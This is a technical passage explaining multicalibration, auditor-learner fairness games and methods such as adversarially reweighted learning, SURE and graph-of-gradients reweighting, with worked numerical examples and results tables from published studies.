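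Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration with a simple loop that can start from an existing model or from a prediction of 0.5 for everyone. The developer first divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, for example ten of width 0.1. A cell consists of the members of one group whose predictions fall in one interval.

The loop goes through the cells, skipping any that are too small to measure, and compares the average prediction in each with the observed rate of y = 1. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the cell by the difference, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. It then continues with the new predictions and stops when a full pass finds nothing to correct.

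Suppose a cell holds 5% of people, the model predicts 0.7 for them and the observed rate is 0.5. The loop lowers their predictions by 0.2, which reduces the squared error E[(h(x) − p(x))²]. Subtracting the average from a set of errors lowers their mean square by the square of that average, so correcting a gap d in a cell with share s lowers the squared error by s × d², here 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. The squared error is always between 0 and 1, so at most 500 steps of this size are possible. If the loop starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, the squared error is at most 0.25 and the limit is 125 steps.

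The same argument shows that the loop ends even when groups overlap. A correction for young renters may worsen the predictions for self-employed renters, and the loop may have to return to them. But every correction lowers the same total, which has a lower limit. A correction lowers the total less when the cell or the gap is smaller. In general, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α⁴ × rho), where rho is the size floor and α is the width of the intervals.

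The finished model is the original model followed by the list of corrections. For a new applicant, the software goes down the list in order and applies each shift if the applicant fits the group and the current prediction lies in the stated interval. The list therefore also records where the original model was wrong and by how much.

### How much data the loop needs, and what it costs in accuracy

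For multiaccuracy, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need a number of labelled examples proportional to

log |G| / (α² × rho),

apart from smaller factors, where |G| is the number of groups. For multicalibration the number is proportional to

log |G| / (α^5.5 × rho^1.5).

The data requirement grows with the logarithm of |G|, so squaring the number of groups only doubles it. Tightening the tolerance α increases it far more. With α = 0.1, ten intervals and a floor of 5%, the loop has to check cells as small as 0.05% of the population.

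Multicalibration can also overfit. The cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier corrections made using the data, so a loop that keeps consulting the same sample can end up correcting its random quirks. Drawing a new sample for every correction would avoid this but waste data. The algorithm instead uses a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to limit what a result reveals about any one record. The loop submits its current average for a cell and receives a new number only if that average is clearly wrong. Otherwise it receives only confirmation that the average is close enough, which gives it less opportunity to fit noise.

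With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 63 million groups defined by the values of four features, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 18. For α = 0.1 and a floor of 5%, the formulas give about 36,000 examples for multiaccuracy and 500 million for multicalibration, leaving out constant factors. These are worst-case guarantees, and the loop may work well with far less data. But a developer with 50,000 records cannot rely on the multicalibration theorem and has to check the corrected model on data that the loop has not used.

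The size floor also excludes some minorities more than others. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted the people in the Adult income data into sets whose members share the same value of every variable. Sets of 25 or fewer contained 37% of non-white people and 9% of white people. The observed rate in such a small set is unreliable. If none of three people has y = 1, the raw estimate is 0%, but a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all rates as equally likely is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 20%. If none of 100 people does, the Bayesian estimate is about 1%. A loop that corrected every small set to its raw rate would often make predictions worse for the people it was meant to help.

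O'Neill and Costello respond with a classifier that can decline to answer. If exactly 50 of 100 people with identical records have y = 1, the evidence favors neither "yes" nor "no" for the group, so the classifier abstains. It was more accurate than the standard models on all three datasets they used, but this comparison leaves out the groups on which it abstained, and someone still has to decide about those.

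Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of existing models, there is a multicalibrated model whose squared error is less than 6α above that of the best model in the set. They also prove that if calibration changes a model's predictions substantially, the change brings them closer to the true probabilities. The extra 6α comes from the tolerance α, not from a conflict between fairness and accuracy. However, the numerical bound is useful only when α is below about 0.04, because a constant prediction of 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.04 multiplies the data requirement by about 150.

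The goal of multi-group learning, a related field, is instead a classifier that does almost as well in each group as the best simple classifier for that group alone. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every group has a simple classifier that makes no mistakes. A group's error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples from the group. Without that assumption, the gap to the best classifier falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Few outcomes in lending or medicine can be predicted perfectly from recorded features, so the slower rate is the realistic one there.

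### The game between auditor and learner

Some developers care more about decisions than about probabilities. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* gives the example of a model that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four groups are equally common, the model accepts half the people of each race and half of each sex, so checking either attribute alone would not reveal the problem.

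The paper's auditor looks for such groups among all those that a class of rules can define. One version concerns the false-positive rate, which is the share of people with y = 0 whom the model wrongly classifies as positive. For every group g, the product

(share of the population that is in g and has y = 0) × |false-positive rate in g − overall false-positive rate|

must be at most a limit γ. The other version, statistical parity, compares acceptance rates and counts everyone in the group, whatever their outcome. In both versions, smaller groups get weaker protection. With γ = 0.005, the false-positive rate may differ by 5 percentage points for a group whose negative cases make up 10% of the population, and by 50 points if they make up 1%.

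The auditor's rules use recorded protected attributes. A developer without those records can run the same procedure on other features, but it then protects only the groups those features define.

In each round, the auditor finds the group with the largest violation, and the learner trains a new model that minimises its errors plus a penalty for the violations. The penalty changes how much each error counts. Suppose the auditor finds too many false positives in a group that contains 10% of all negative cases, and gives the violation a weight of 5. A false positive then counts as 5.5 errors instead of 1 if the person is in the group, and as 0.5 if not. The learner can apply these error weights through ordinary weighted training.

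One version of the algorithm adds random noise to the learner's costs and provably gets close to the best achievable result in a limited number of rounds, though the formula gives about 100 million rounds for 2,000 people, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence. In the other version, fictitious play, each side responds to the average of what its opponent has done so far. This version is faster per round, but it is guaranteed to succeed only as the number of rounds grows without bound. Like the method of Diana and colleagues, both versions pick at random among many models, and their guarantees assume that each side solves its training problem exactly.

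Retraining a model in every round can be slow on large datasets. *M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) avoids this in minimax training by using gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small ones. The method updates the group weights each time it adds a small model. It requires group membership to be recorded.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested fictitious play on four datasets, using false-positive rates to measure fairness. The auditor could choose any group whose members each had a weighted sum of protected attributes above a cutoff. They compared the results with those of a method that equalises false-positive rates for one attribute at a time.

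On Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities, the subgroup method reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group with 10% of the data, that is a drop from a difference of 26 percentage points to less than 5. On a small dataset about students, the subgroup method removed every violation it could detect and added about two percentage points of error. The one-attribute method added more than three and still left a violation of at least 0.002. On law-school data, the one-attribute method did almost as well as the subgroup method, but it did much worse on Adult. The subgroup method had still not settled there after about 180,000 rounds, although it had produced many useful models.

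The practical auditor used linear regression to search for groups and could have missed some. To check whether it had, Kearns and colleagues limited the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to the percentages of white and black residents and examined 400 groups one by one. At first, 61% of these groups had violations above 0.02, and the model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly black ones. After a few rounds the pattern reversed, then reversed again, and the swings became smaller. By round 1,301, no group had a violation above 0.0028.

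The study measured all these results on its training data. They show that the game can find good compromises between error and equality, but not that the compromises hold for new people. The exhaustive check also covered only two of the full dataset's 18 attributes.

### Why the search can be hard

Both the correction loop and the game depend on finding a group that violates the standard. If G is small enough, a computer can check every group, as it can for the 63 million groups in the earlier example. But if groups can combine any number of the 100 features, there are about 5 × 10^47 of them, because each feature can be required, excluded or ignored.

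A faster search has to exploit some pattern, which makes it equivalent to the problem of weak agnostic learning. In that problem, the learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels. If some rule in the class predicts the labels a little better than a coin toss, the learner must find a rule that also beats the coin toss, though perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the labels well.

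Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a hidden group that makes up a tenth of them. The rule "accepted if in the group, otherwise rejected" matches the lender's decisions 56% of the time. An auditor who can find rules that predict the decisions better than a coin toss can therefore find groups with unequal acceptance rates. Conversely, someone with a learning problem can present its labels as a lender's decisions and ask the auditor to find such a group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves both directions for acceptance rates and false-positive rates.

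Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the same equivalence for multicalibration. At each prediction level, they label people by the difference between prediction and outcome. If the model is miscalibrated for a group, membership in that group correlates with these labels. The learner may return a rule outside G, but the loop still lowers the squared error by shifting predictions along that rule.

The general problem is hard under cryptographic assumptions. Cryptography relies on functions that are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. If membership in the violated group follows such a function, a search without the key finds no pattern to exploit. So if such functions exist, no efficient method can find the violated group in every class of easily computed groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* states a similar result for simpler rules, including combinations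 of yes-or-no features, but the cryptographic result is the better guide because the paper's theorem does not name the "standard" complexity assumptions it relies on.

Difficulty can also arise after the search. Ardeshir and colleagues consider groups that are few enough to list, each with a perfect simple classifier that is easy to find. Choosing one classifier per group so that the classifiers agree wherever groups overlap is still NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. In some cases, they can avoid the problem by letting the classifiers disagree and using data to settle the disagreements.

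These results concern the worst case. Real groups of disadvantaged people are not defined by encryption functions, and ordinary learning software often finds useful patterns in problems that are hard in theory. The equivalence applies separately to each dataset, so software that solves the learning problem on a lender's data can also audit that lender. When a heuristic search finds a violated group, anyone can verify the violation by counting, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

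### What an audit costs and covers

An audit of a fixed model is easier than a correction, because the predictions do not change while the auditor examines the data. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, write the multicalibration error as the largest value of

|E[c(x) × w(h(x)) × (y − h(x))]|,

where c selects a group and w selects a prediction level. For a single cell, this is the cell's share of the population times its calibration gap. The estimate's uncertainty is proportional to √(log(2 |C| |W|)/n), where |C| is the number of groups, |W| is the number of levels and n is the number of people.

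With 63 million groups, ten levels and 100,000 people, the square root is about 0.014. Ignoring constants, this corresponds to a gap of 3 percentage points in a cell with half the population and 29 points in a cell with 5%. An audit of this size can therefore miss a serious error in a small cell even if its search is perfect.

Futami and Ishida also cover data in which some outcomes are missing. Suppose an auditor has a sample of confirmed positive cases and a second sample of people with unknown outcomes, and knows that 10% of the population is positive. If a fifth of the confirmed cases fall in one cell, positive cases in that cell make up 2% of the population. If the model's predictions for the cell add up to 3% of the population, they are too high. The method assumes that the confirmed cases are a random sample of all positive cases. If doctors diagnose one group less often than another,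 the audit will underestimate the share of positive cases in that group.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated decision systems, and the EU's AI Act imposes auditing requirements on high-risk systems, but outside auditors may not have the model itself. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies an auditor who can only submit cases and see the answers, and who wants to estimate the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two groups to within ε. Choosing the cases carefully takes a number of queries at most proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for estimating a rate from random cases. For ε = 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000, but the first bound also has a factor that depends on how complex the comparison between groups is.

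Their method also works when an owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as each answer has less than a one-half chance of being falsified. But it requires a short list of known, non-overlapping groups. It reduces the work of measuring disparities but does not help discover which groups to measure.

Practical tools for multicalibration also cover fewer groups than the theory allows. O'Neill and Costello report that implementations seldom consider more than two or three protected variables, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Calling a model multicalibrated is therefore informative only with the class of groups, the minimum group size and the tolerance specified.

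### Groups set by x, and groups set by x and y

A predictor that output the true probability p(x) for everyone would satisfy multicalibration for every class of groups. Among people with the same x, c(x) and w(p(x)) are constant and y − p(x) averages zero, so the formula above equals zero when h(x) = p(x), whatever groups and levels the auditor selects. As noted earlier, such a predictor also gives each of these groups the lowest loss that its features allow.

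Groups defined by the inputs can conflict only when the model is too simple. Ardeshir and colleagues describe two overlapping groups, with a third of the population only in the first, a third in both, and a third only in the second. Half the people who are only in the first group are positive, as are two thirds of those in both groups and none of those only in the second. If a model must give everyone the same answer, "positive" gives the lowest error for the first group and "negative" the lowest for the second. A model that answers "positive" for everyone in the first group and "negative" for everyone else has the same error on the first group as always answering "positive". It also lowers the second group's error to a sixth, from a third when the answer is always "negative".

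If group membership can also depend on the outcome y, even the ideal predictor cannot give every group its best prediction. Suppose 90% of people with identical features repay their loans. The best prediction is 1 for those who repaid and 0 for those who defaulted, so the true probability of 0.9 is off by 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. Any change that helps one group hurts the other, and more data of the same kind will not remove this conflict.

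False-positive rates involve groups of this kind, because they compare only people with y = 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forecast for ten days in two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain each day in the first city and 20% in the second, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rains in each city. Yet on dry days the average forecast is still 80% in the first city and 20% in the second, so the first city's mayor can complain that the forecaster was too pessimistic about its sunny days, even though nobody could have identified those days in advance.

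The paper makes the same point about Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. To equalize false-positive rates, a testing company might have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions for them and for everyone else, even if Ashkenazi customers then have a higher false-positive rate.

This argument depends on accepting the true probabilities as a fair basis for the decision. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, its members may really be less likely to repay, and an accurate model will reproduce that disadvantage. Someone who wants to counteract it may choose equal error rates, knowing that they conflict with accurate prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim that multicalibration does not serve.

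### Groups that x does not describe

None of these guarantees covers a group that the recorded features do not describe. Suppose that at every value of x, half the applicants belong to an unrecorded group, and 60% of that group and 80% of the others repay. The true probability of repayment given x is then 70% for everyone. A model that predicts 70% is perfectly multicalibrated for every class of rules on x, yet it overestimates repayment by ten percentage points for the unrecorded group and underestimates it by ten for everyone else.

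A close match between the minority and a group in G gives some protection, but less than one might expect. Let the minority have share m, let the group in G have share s, and let d be the share of people who belong to one but not the other. If the model's average prediction is within α of the truth in the group from G, its average error in the minority is at most

(α × s + d) / m.

This holds because each prediction for a mismatched person can be off by at most 1. Suppose each group makes up 10% of the population and the two share nine tenths of their members. Then d is 2%, and with α = 0.01 the bound is 21 percentage points. The real error may be much smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a large one.

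Some groups have characteristic features, but no feature determines who belongs to them. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats the population as a mixture of such groups. If a person's features make them 70% likely to belong to one group and 30% likely to belong to another, one of the paper's two measures divides the model's error on that person between the groups in those proportions. Because these probabilities depend only on the person's features, multicalibration methods can be extended to them.

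Dai and colleagues' algorithm keeps predictions calibrated for every plausible division of the population at once, without first trying to find the true groups. After T predictions, the total calibration error in any group is at most proportional to √T, compared with T^(2/3) for a method that first sorts people into groups and then learns to predict. For a million predictions, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Unlike the sorting method, the algorithm does not need the groups to be clearly separated.

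However, their model assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of y = 1 regardless of group. This assumption fails in the lending example, where members of the minority repay less often than other applicants with identical records.

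## Training against an adversary that must find a pattern in the errors

In the lending example, the outcome y weakly predicts who belongs to the unrecorded group, but the recorded features don't. Of every 100 applicants, 30 default, and 20 of those 30 belong to the group, although it makes up half of all applicants. A training method that gives defaulters more weight therefore also gives the group more weight, even though no one knows who is in it.

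Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which Lahoti and colleagues published in 2020, can use such hints because its adversary takes both x and y as input. The developer restricts the adversary to a simple function of x and y instead of setting a minimum group size. Such a function can pick out a region where many people have high losses, but not an arbitrary list of individuals.

### Two models and a weight formula

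ARL trains two models together. The learner h predicts the outcome from x. Lahoti and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The adversary f takes x and y and gives each person a score between 0 and 1. Theirs was linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In a training set of n people, person i has the weight

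λ_i = 1 + n × f_i / (f_1 + … + f_n),

and the two models play the game

min over h, max over f, of λ_1 ℓ_1 + … + λ_n ℓ_n,

where ℓ_i is person i's cross-entropy loss.

Suppose four people have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. The first two each have a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.9/2 = 2.8, and the other two each have a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1/2 = 1.2.

Dividing by the sum of the scores stops the adversary from raising the weighted loss without limit by scaling up every weight. A negative weight would reward the learner for its errors, and a weight of zero would remove a person from training. The formula prevents both, because the scores are never negative and the 1 keeps every weight above zero.

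The two models take turns updating. The adversary adjusts its coefficients to raise the weighted loss, and then the learner adjusts its parameters to lower it. After training, the developer discards the adversary, so a prediction for a new applicant does not require y.

Dividing the objective by n shows what ARL minimises:

average loss + (f_1 ℓ_1 + … + f_n ℓ_n) / (f_1 + … + f_n).

The second term is the loss of a candidate group in which each person's score is their degree of membership. ARL therefore minimises the average loss plus the loss of the group the adversary has found. Minimax training would minimise only the group's loss.

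The second term doesn't limit how small the group can be. Suppose the same four people have losses of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average loss is 0.525 and the score-weighted loss is 0.825. The adversary can increase the score-weighted loss by raising the score of anyone whose loss is above 0.825 and lowering everyone else's. Lowering the second person's score therefore increases it, even though that person's loss of 0.8 is well above average. If the adversary could set each score separately, it would end up selecting only the first person, whose weight would be 5 while everyone else's would be 1. In a training set of 1,000 people, the selected person's weight would be 1,001.

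Only the adversary's simplicity prevents this, because a linear adversary cannot lower one person's score without also lowering the scores of people with similar records and the same outcome.

### Results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on 40,701 people in the Adult income data, 27,479 law students whose bar-exam results the model predicted, and 7,215 people in the COMPAS data. They removed race and sex from the data and trained on 70% of the people. They chose settings such as the learning rate for the best overall AUC, so group labels had no influence on training. They then used race and sex to calculate the test AUC for black and white people, for men and women, and for the four combinations. To offset the extra parameters in ARL's adversary, they gave the competing methods larger networks.

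Some of the competing methods use the protected attribute. Inverse-probability weighting weights each person by one divided by their group's share of the data, or by one divided by the share of people with the same group and outcome. MinDiff is the gap-closing method discussed earlier. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Adult: worst group | Adult: everyone | Law school: worst group | Law school: everyone | COMPAS: worst group | COMPAS: everyone |
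|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.867 | 0.898 | 0.790 | 0.813 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| DRO | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.638 | 0.662 | 0.572 | 0.619 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.899 | 0.683 | 0.709 | 0.616 | 0.699 |
| Weighting by group | 0.876 | 0.897 | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.679 | 0.744 |
| Weighting by group and outcome | 0.877 | 0.897 | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.678 | 0.727 |
| MinDiff | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
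| ARL | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.658 | 0.743 |

Compared with average-loss training, ARL raised the worst group's AUC by 0.014 on Adult and 0.008 on the law-school data, and raised the overall AUC on both. On COMPAS, it lowered the worst group's AUC from 0.674 to 0.658. This drop is twice as large as the law-school gain, which Lahoti and colleagues count as an improvement, but they describe the drop as no notable change.

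Differences this small may be due to chance. The ten runs differ in the network's random starting values, so the variation between them does not measure how much the result depends on which people are in the test set. The COMPAS test set has about 2,200 people. Even for a group with a quarter of them, the sampling error in the AUC would be about 0.02, although the error in the difference between two models is smaller when both are tested on the same people.

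On Adult, the benefit went mainly to women. The AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942 for black women, the smallest group, and from 0.881 to 0.927 for white women. For white men it hardly changed, from 0.879 to 0.881, which left them the worst-served group. With average-loss training, the AUC for black women varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.024.

ARL beat DRO on every dataset, but this was a weak test because neither version of DRO raised the worst group's AUC or the overall AUC by more than 0.002 over average-loss training. The tuned version did raise the AUC for black women on Adult from 0.875 to 0.933. A conference reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues asked to see a dataset on which DRO helps. The comparison with inverse-probability weighting is more impressive, because ARL did better on two of the three datasets without knowing anyone's group. Lahoti and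 colleagues say this is because weighting by group gives extra weight to everyone in a small group, including people for whom the model already works well, while ARL gives it only where the model makes errors.

Lahoti and colleagues suspect that ARL did not help on COMPAS because the dataset's recorded outcomes contain many errors and race is hard to infer from its other data. They acknowledge that they did not formally study this. One reviewer found it surprising and worrying that race would be hard to infer from records of arrests and prior offences, which are known to be racially biased. The overall review of their paper called a clear explanation critically important because researchers use COMPAS as a standard test.

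### How much comes from balancing the outcomes

In the Adult data, 23% of people are high earners. ARL gave all of them high weights, including those the model already classified correctly, while correctly classified low earners had weights near 1. Most weights were close to 1 or 4. The average weight in ARL is always 2, so if every high earner has a weight of 4, high earners carry 0.23 × 4/2 = 46% of the total weight. These weights nearly balanced the two outcomes, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as an unplanned side effect.

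They also varied the share of high earners among women in the training data. When only 10% of the women were high earners, the high earners had much higher weights than the other women. As their share rose, their weights fell and the other women's weights rose.

The results for black women on Adult suggest that this balancing matters a lot. Their AUC was 0.875 with average-loss training, 0.883 with weighting by group, 0.932 with weighting by group and outcome, and 0.942 with ARL. Most of the improvement therefore appears once the weights take the outcome into account. On the law-school data, however, weighting by group and outcome lowered the worst group's AUC while ARL raised it, so balancing cannot explain all of ARL's gains.

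The study did not include a method that balances the outcomes and ignores the groups. A developer should try such a method before ARL, because it requires neither an adversary nor the protected attribute.

Weights that depend on the outcome also distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose 20% of people with certain features are high earners, and high earners have a weight of 4 while everyone else has a weight of 1. The prediction with the lowest weighted cross-entropy is then

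(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%.

AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so it may not reveal this error. A lender that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to set interest rates, would have to recalibrate the model on unweighted data.

In the lending example, the distortion removes almost all the benefit. The ordinary model predicts a 70% chance of repayment for everyone, when 60% would be right for the unrecorded group. As ARL gives defaulters more weight, the prediction falls past 60%. At any prediction above 50%, defaulters have higher losses than people who repaid, so the adversary can put all its extra weight on defaulters. Raising the prediction from 50% to 51% would lower the average loss by about 0.008 but raise the defaulters' loss by about 0.02. The best prediction under ARL's objective is therefore 50%. This lowers the unrecorded group's mean loss only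 from 0.696 to 0.693 and raises everyone else's from 0.526 to 0.693.

This is an extreme case, because the features contain no information about repayment and both models train until neither can improve. But it shows that even a linear adversary can be too strong. It can always separate people by outcome, because y is one of its inputs.

### Small groups and wrongly recorded outcomes

Lahoti and colleagues used the Adult data to test how two common faults in training data affect ARL. They altered the training data but left the test set unchanged.

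"Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning" varied the share of women in the training data by drawing more records from one sex and fewer from the other while keeping the total fixed. ARL had a higher AUC for women than DRO and average-loss training at every share tested. Surprisingly, average-loss training got worse for women as their share rose. The paper attributes this to the resampling, which raised the share of women by repeating their records and discarding men's, leaving less information in the training data.

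They also flipped the recorded outcome for a random share of people. DRO's minimum group size was a fifth of the data, and it performed about as well as ARL for women until a fifth of the outcomes were wrong, after which its AUC dropped sharply. Wrong records could then fill an entire group of the minimum size, so DRO could end up training almost entirely on them.

ARL also lost accuracy as more of the recorded outcomes were wrong. When one outcome is rare, random flips cause a higher error rate among the people recorded as having it. If 23% of people are high earners and a random 20% of all outcomes are flipped, 18.4% of people are correctly recorded as high earners and 15.4% wrongly so. Nearly half of the recorded high earners are then errors, so an adversary that gives high weight to the rarer outcome also gives high weight to many of these errors.

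Random flips are also the kind of error that ARL should handle best, because they follow no pattern in x. Suppose instead that a lender's staff often record repaid loans as defaults in one district. A linear adversary can easily find recorded defaults in that district, and ARL then gives the false records more weight in training. The experiment did not test such errors.

### How flexible the adversary should be

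A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used, but their paper gives no results for flexible adversaries. Another reviewer of the paper suspected that flexible adversaries simply find outliers, asked whether this was why the linear version did best, and suggested plotting the regions that adversaries of different sizes select.

Martinez and colleagues tested larger adversaries, with one or two hidden layers of 256 or 512 units, on Adult, law-school, COMPAS and hospital data. Results varied between datasets, but ARL generally had a lower loss on small worst-case groups than average-loss training did. When the adversary could also see the features the learner had computed internally, the predictions in most cases moved close to uniform guessing, as the theory of the critical size predicts for an adversary without limits.

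The average-loss term in ARL's objective does not prevent this. A linear adversary can give more weight to one outcome across a broad region, but a flexible adversary can give more weight to the less likely outcome separately at every x and so push all the predictions towards 50%, as in the lending example.

The preprint by Martinez and colleagues also gives ARL's accuracy by race on Adult, again using a scoring method that penalises unsure models. The version of ARL that they selected for the worst-off 15% of people was between 52% and 53% accurate for every racial group. The version for the worst-off 40% was 69% accurate for white people and 78% for Black people, compared with 80% and 88% for Blind Pareto Fairness.

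None of these adversaries was linear, so the results do not show how ARL performs in the form that Lahoti and colleagues recommend. They do show that the choice of adversary matters and that its effect is hard to predict. A minimum group size of 10% specifies how small a group can be, but nobody can tell from "two layers of 256 units" how small a group the adversary will choose.

A developer can at least inspect the weights after training. If they cluster near 1 and 4, about a third of people have the higher weight, because the weights average 2. If a few people have weights of 50 or 100, the adversary has probably found outliers.

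### Significance tests in place of an adversary

Chakrabarti's method, SURE, replaces the trained adversary with a search for boxes. A box is a set of ranges for a few features, such as "aged 18 to 25 with fewer than two years in the job". SURE trains the classifier briefly, looks for a box with significantly more errors than expected, increases the weight of everyone in it, and repeats.

To find a box, SURE first divides each feature's range into bins that each contain at least 30 correctly and 30 wrongly classified people. For each bin, it compares the share of all errors that fall in the bin with the share of all correct predictions that do. Suppose a model misclassifies 200 people and classifies 800 correctly, and one bin contains 40 of the errors and 80 of the correct predictions. The shares are 20% and 10%. The standard error of the difference is

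√(0.2 × 0.8/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/800) = 0.030.

The difference of 0.10 exceeds two standard errors, so the bin counts as high-risk. With 30 errors instead of 40, the difference would be 0.05, just below the threshold of 0.055. SURE merges neighbouring high-risk bins and keeps the feature with the largest total difference. It then searches the remaining features among the people in that range and stops when another feature would no longer improve the box. If it finds no significant box, it leaves the weights unchanged, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

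A threshold of two standard errors still allows false alarms. Chakrabarti's COMPAS data had 452 features, so even with one test per feature, about ten would exceed the threshold by chance if there were no real pattern. The paper notes that a developer can raise the threshold when there are many features, but keeps it at two for simplicity.

Anyone who implements SURE should also check how it updates the weights. In the published pseudocode, each weight starts at 1/n, and the update adds 1 to the weight of each person in the box before halving and rescaling. Taken literally, this would give a box of 100 people in a dataset of 1,000 about 99% of the total weight.

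Unlike ARL, SURE gives the same weight to people with the same features, whatever their outcomes. The best prediction at each x is therefore still the true probability, and scattered wrong outcomes do not gain weight individually. SURE helps when the model has failed to learn a local pattern in the features, but it cannot help a group that x does not describe, such as the unrecorded group in the lending example.

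Chakrabarti tested this with simulated data in which 2,500 people followed a simple pattern, with a fifth of their outcomes flipped. Small groups of 200 people each followed a different pattern. ARL did well when there were two such groups and a single straight line could separate both from most of the majority. It often did worse with four groups placed around the majority, because no single line could isolate them all. SURE can correct one group at a time, and it had the best worst-group accuracy in most settings. With four groups, 76% of the people in SURE's boxes came from a single small group.

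SURE also beat ARL and Blind Pareto Fairness on Adult, law-school and COMPAS data. These tests are less relevant to missing attributes because all the methods received race, sex and, for COMPAS, age as inputs, although the features weren't marked as protected. On COMPAS, SURE's boxes included "sex is female" and "age under 25". Chakrabarti also balanced the outcomes in every dataset before training, which removed the imbalance that seems to explain much of ARL's gain on Adult.

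### Sharing weights between people with similar gradients

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, keep ARL's adversarial game but try to stop the adversary from singling out individuals. Their method links each person to the people for whom the model would need the most similar corrections, and bases each person's weight partly on those neighbours.

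The correction comes from the gradient of the learner's last layer, calculated for each person by multiplying the features the learner has computed internally by the size of the prediction error. If the features are (2, 1) and the error is 0.5, the result is (1, 0.5). Each person's neighbours are the K people with the closest results. The experiments used K values of 3, 10 and 30, and the choice made little difference. The adversary averages the raw scores of a person and their neighbours before it calculates a weight, so a lone outlier loses most of its extra weight while a consistent group keeps it. For example, if one person has a raw score of 0.9 and three neighbours each have 0.1, the average is 0.3, but if all four have 0.9, it stays at 0.9.

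Luo and colleagues argue that gradients contain more information about the protected attribute a than the input features x do. Their theorem compares gradients with x alone, but ARL's adversary also receives the label y. For a given learner, the gradient depends only on x and y, so it cannot contain information about a that x and y lack. It may still make a group easier for a simple adversary to find.

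The paper compares the methods on COMPAS, 114,321 insurance records from BNP Paribas Cardif, and MIMIC-III, which contains hospital records for 53,423 patients. The MIMIC-III figures show how often the correct diagnosis was among the model's top 20 predictions. The paper describes the other figures as AUC, in percent.

| Method | COMPAS: worst group | COMPAS: everyone | BNP: worst group | BNP: everyone | MIMIC-III: worst group | MIMIC-III: everyone |
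|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 41.1 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 73.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| DRO | 44.2 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 68.6 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| ARL | 44.3 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 68.8 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Graph of gradients | 44.9 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 69.6 | 20.5 | 23.3 |

The graph of gradients had the highest AUC for the worst group on all three datasets, but it beat ARL by at most 1.4 percentage points. On COMPAS, every method's AUC for the worst group was below 50%, which is worse than random ranking. On BNP, even the best method was barely above 50%. Along with these gains, each fairness method lowered the overall AUC by four to eight points on COMPAS and BNP.

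Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over neighbours. On BNP, the worst group's AUC was 50.3% with the full method, 50.0% without gradients and 49.3% without the graph. The method increases training time from 2.7 to 6.4 seconds per pass through MIMIC-III on one graphics processor, but does not slow prediction.

Luo and colleagues also changed the outcomes of 10% of people and found that their method lost less worst-group performance than the other methods. However, they treated the false outcomes as correct when they scored the models, so a model could gain by reproducing the errors. Lahoti and colleagues avoided this by scoring against the original outcomes. Averaging may also offer less protection when many records are wrong, because people with similar features and wrongly recorded outcomes have similar gradients, so the method may link them to each other.

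Training stopped when accuracy for the worst group in a validation set had not improved for 20 passes. This stopping rule requires the protected attribute for the people in that set, so the study does not show how the method would perform without any group labels. On BNP, the authors defined the groups by four columns that they selected with a statistical test. These columns have coded names such as "v22", so the groups do not represent known demographic categories.

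### Other evidence on ARL

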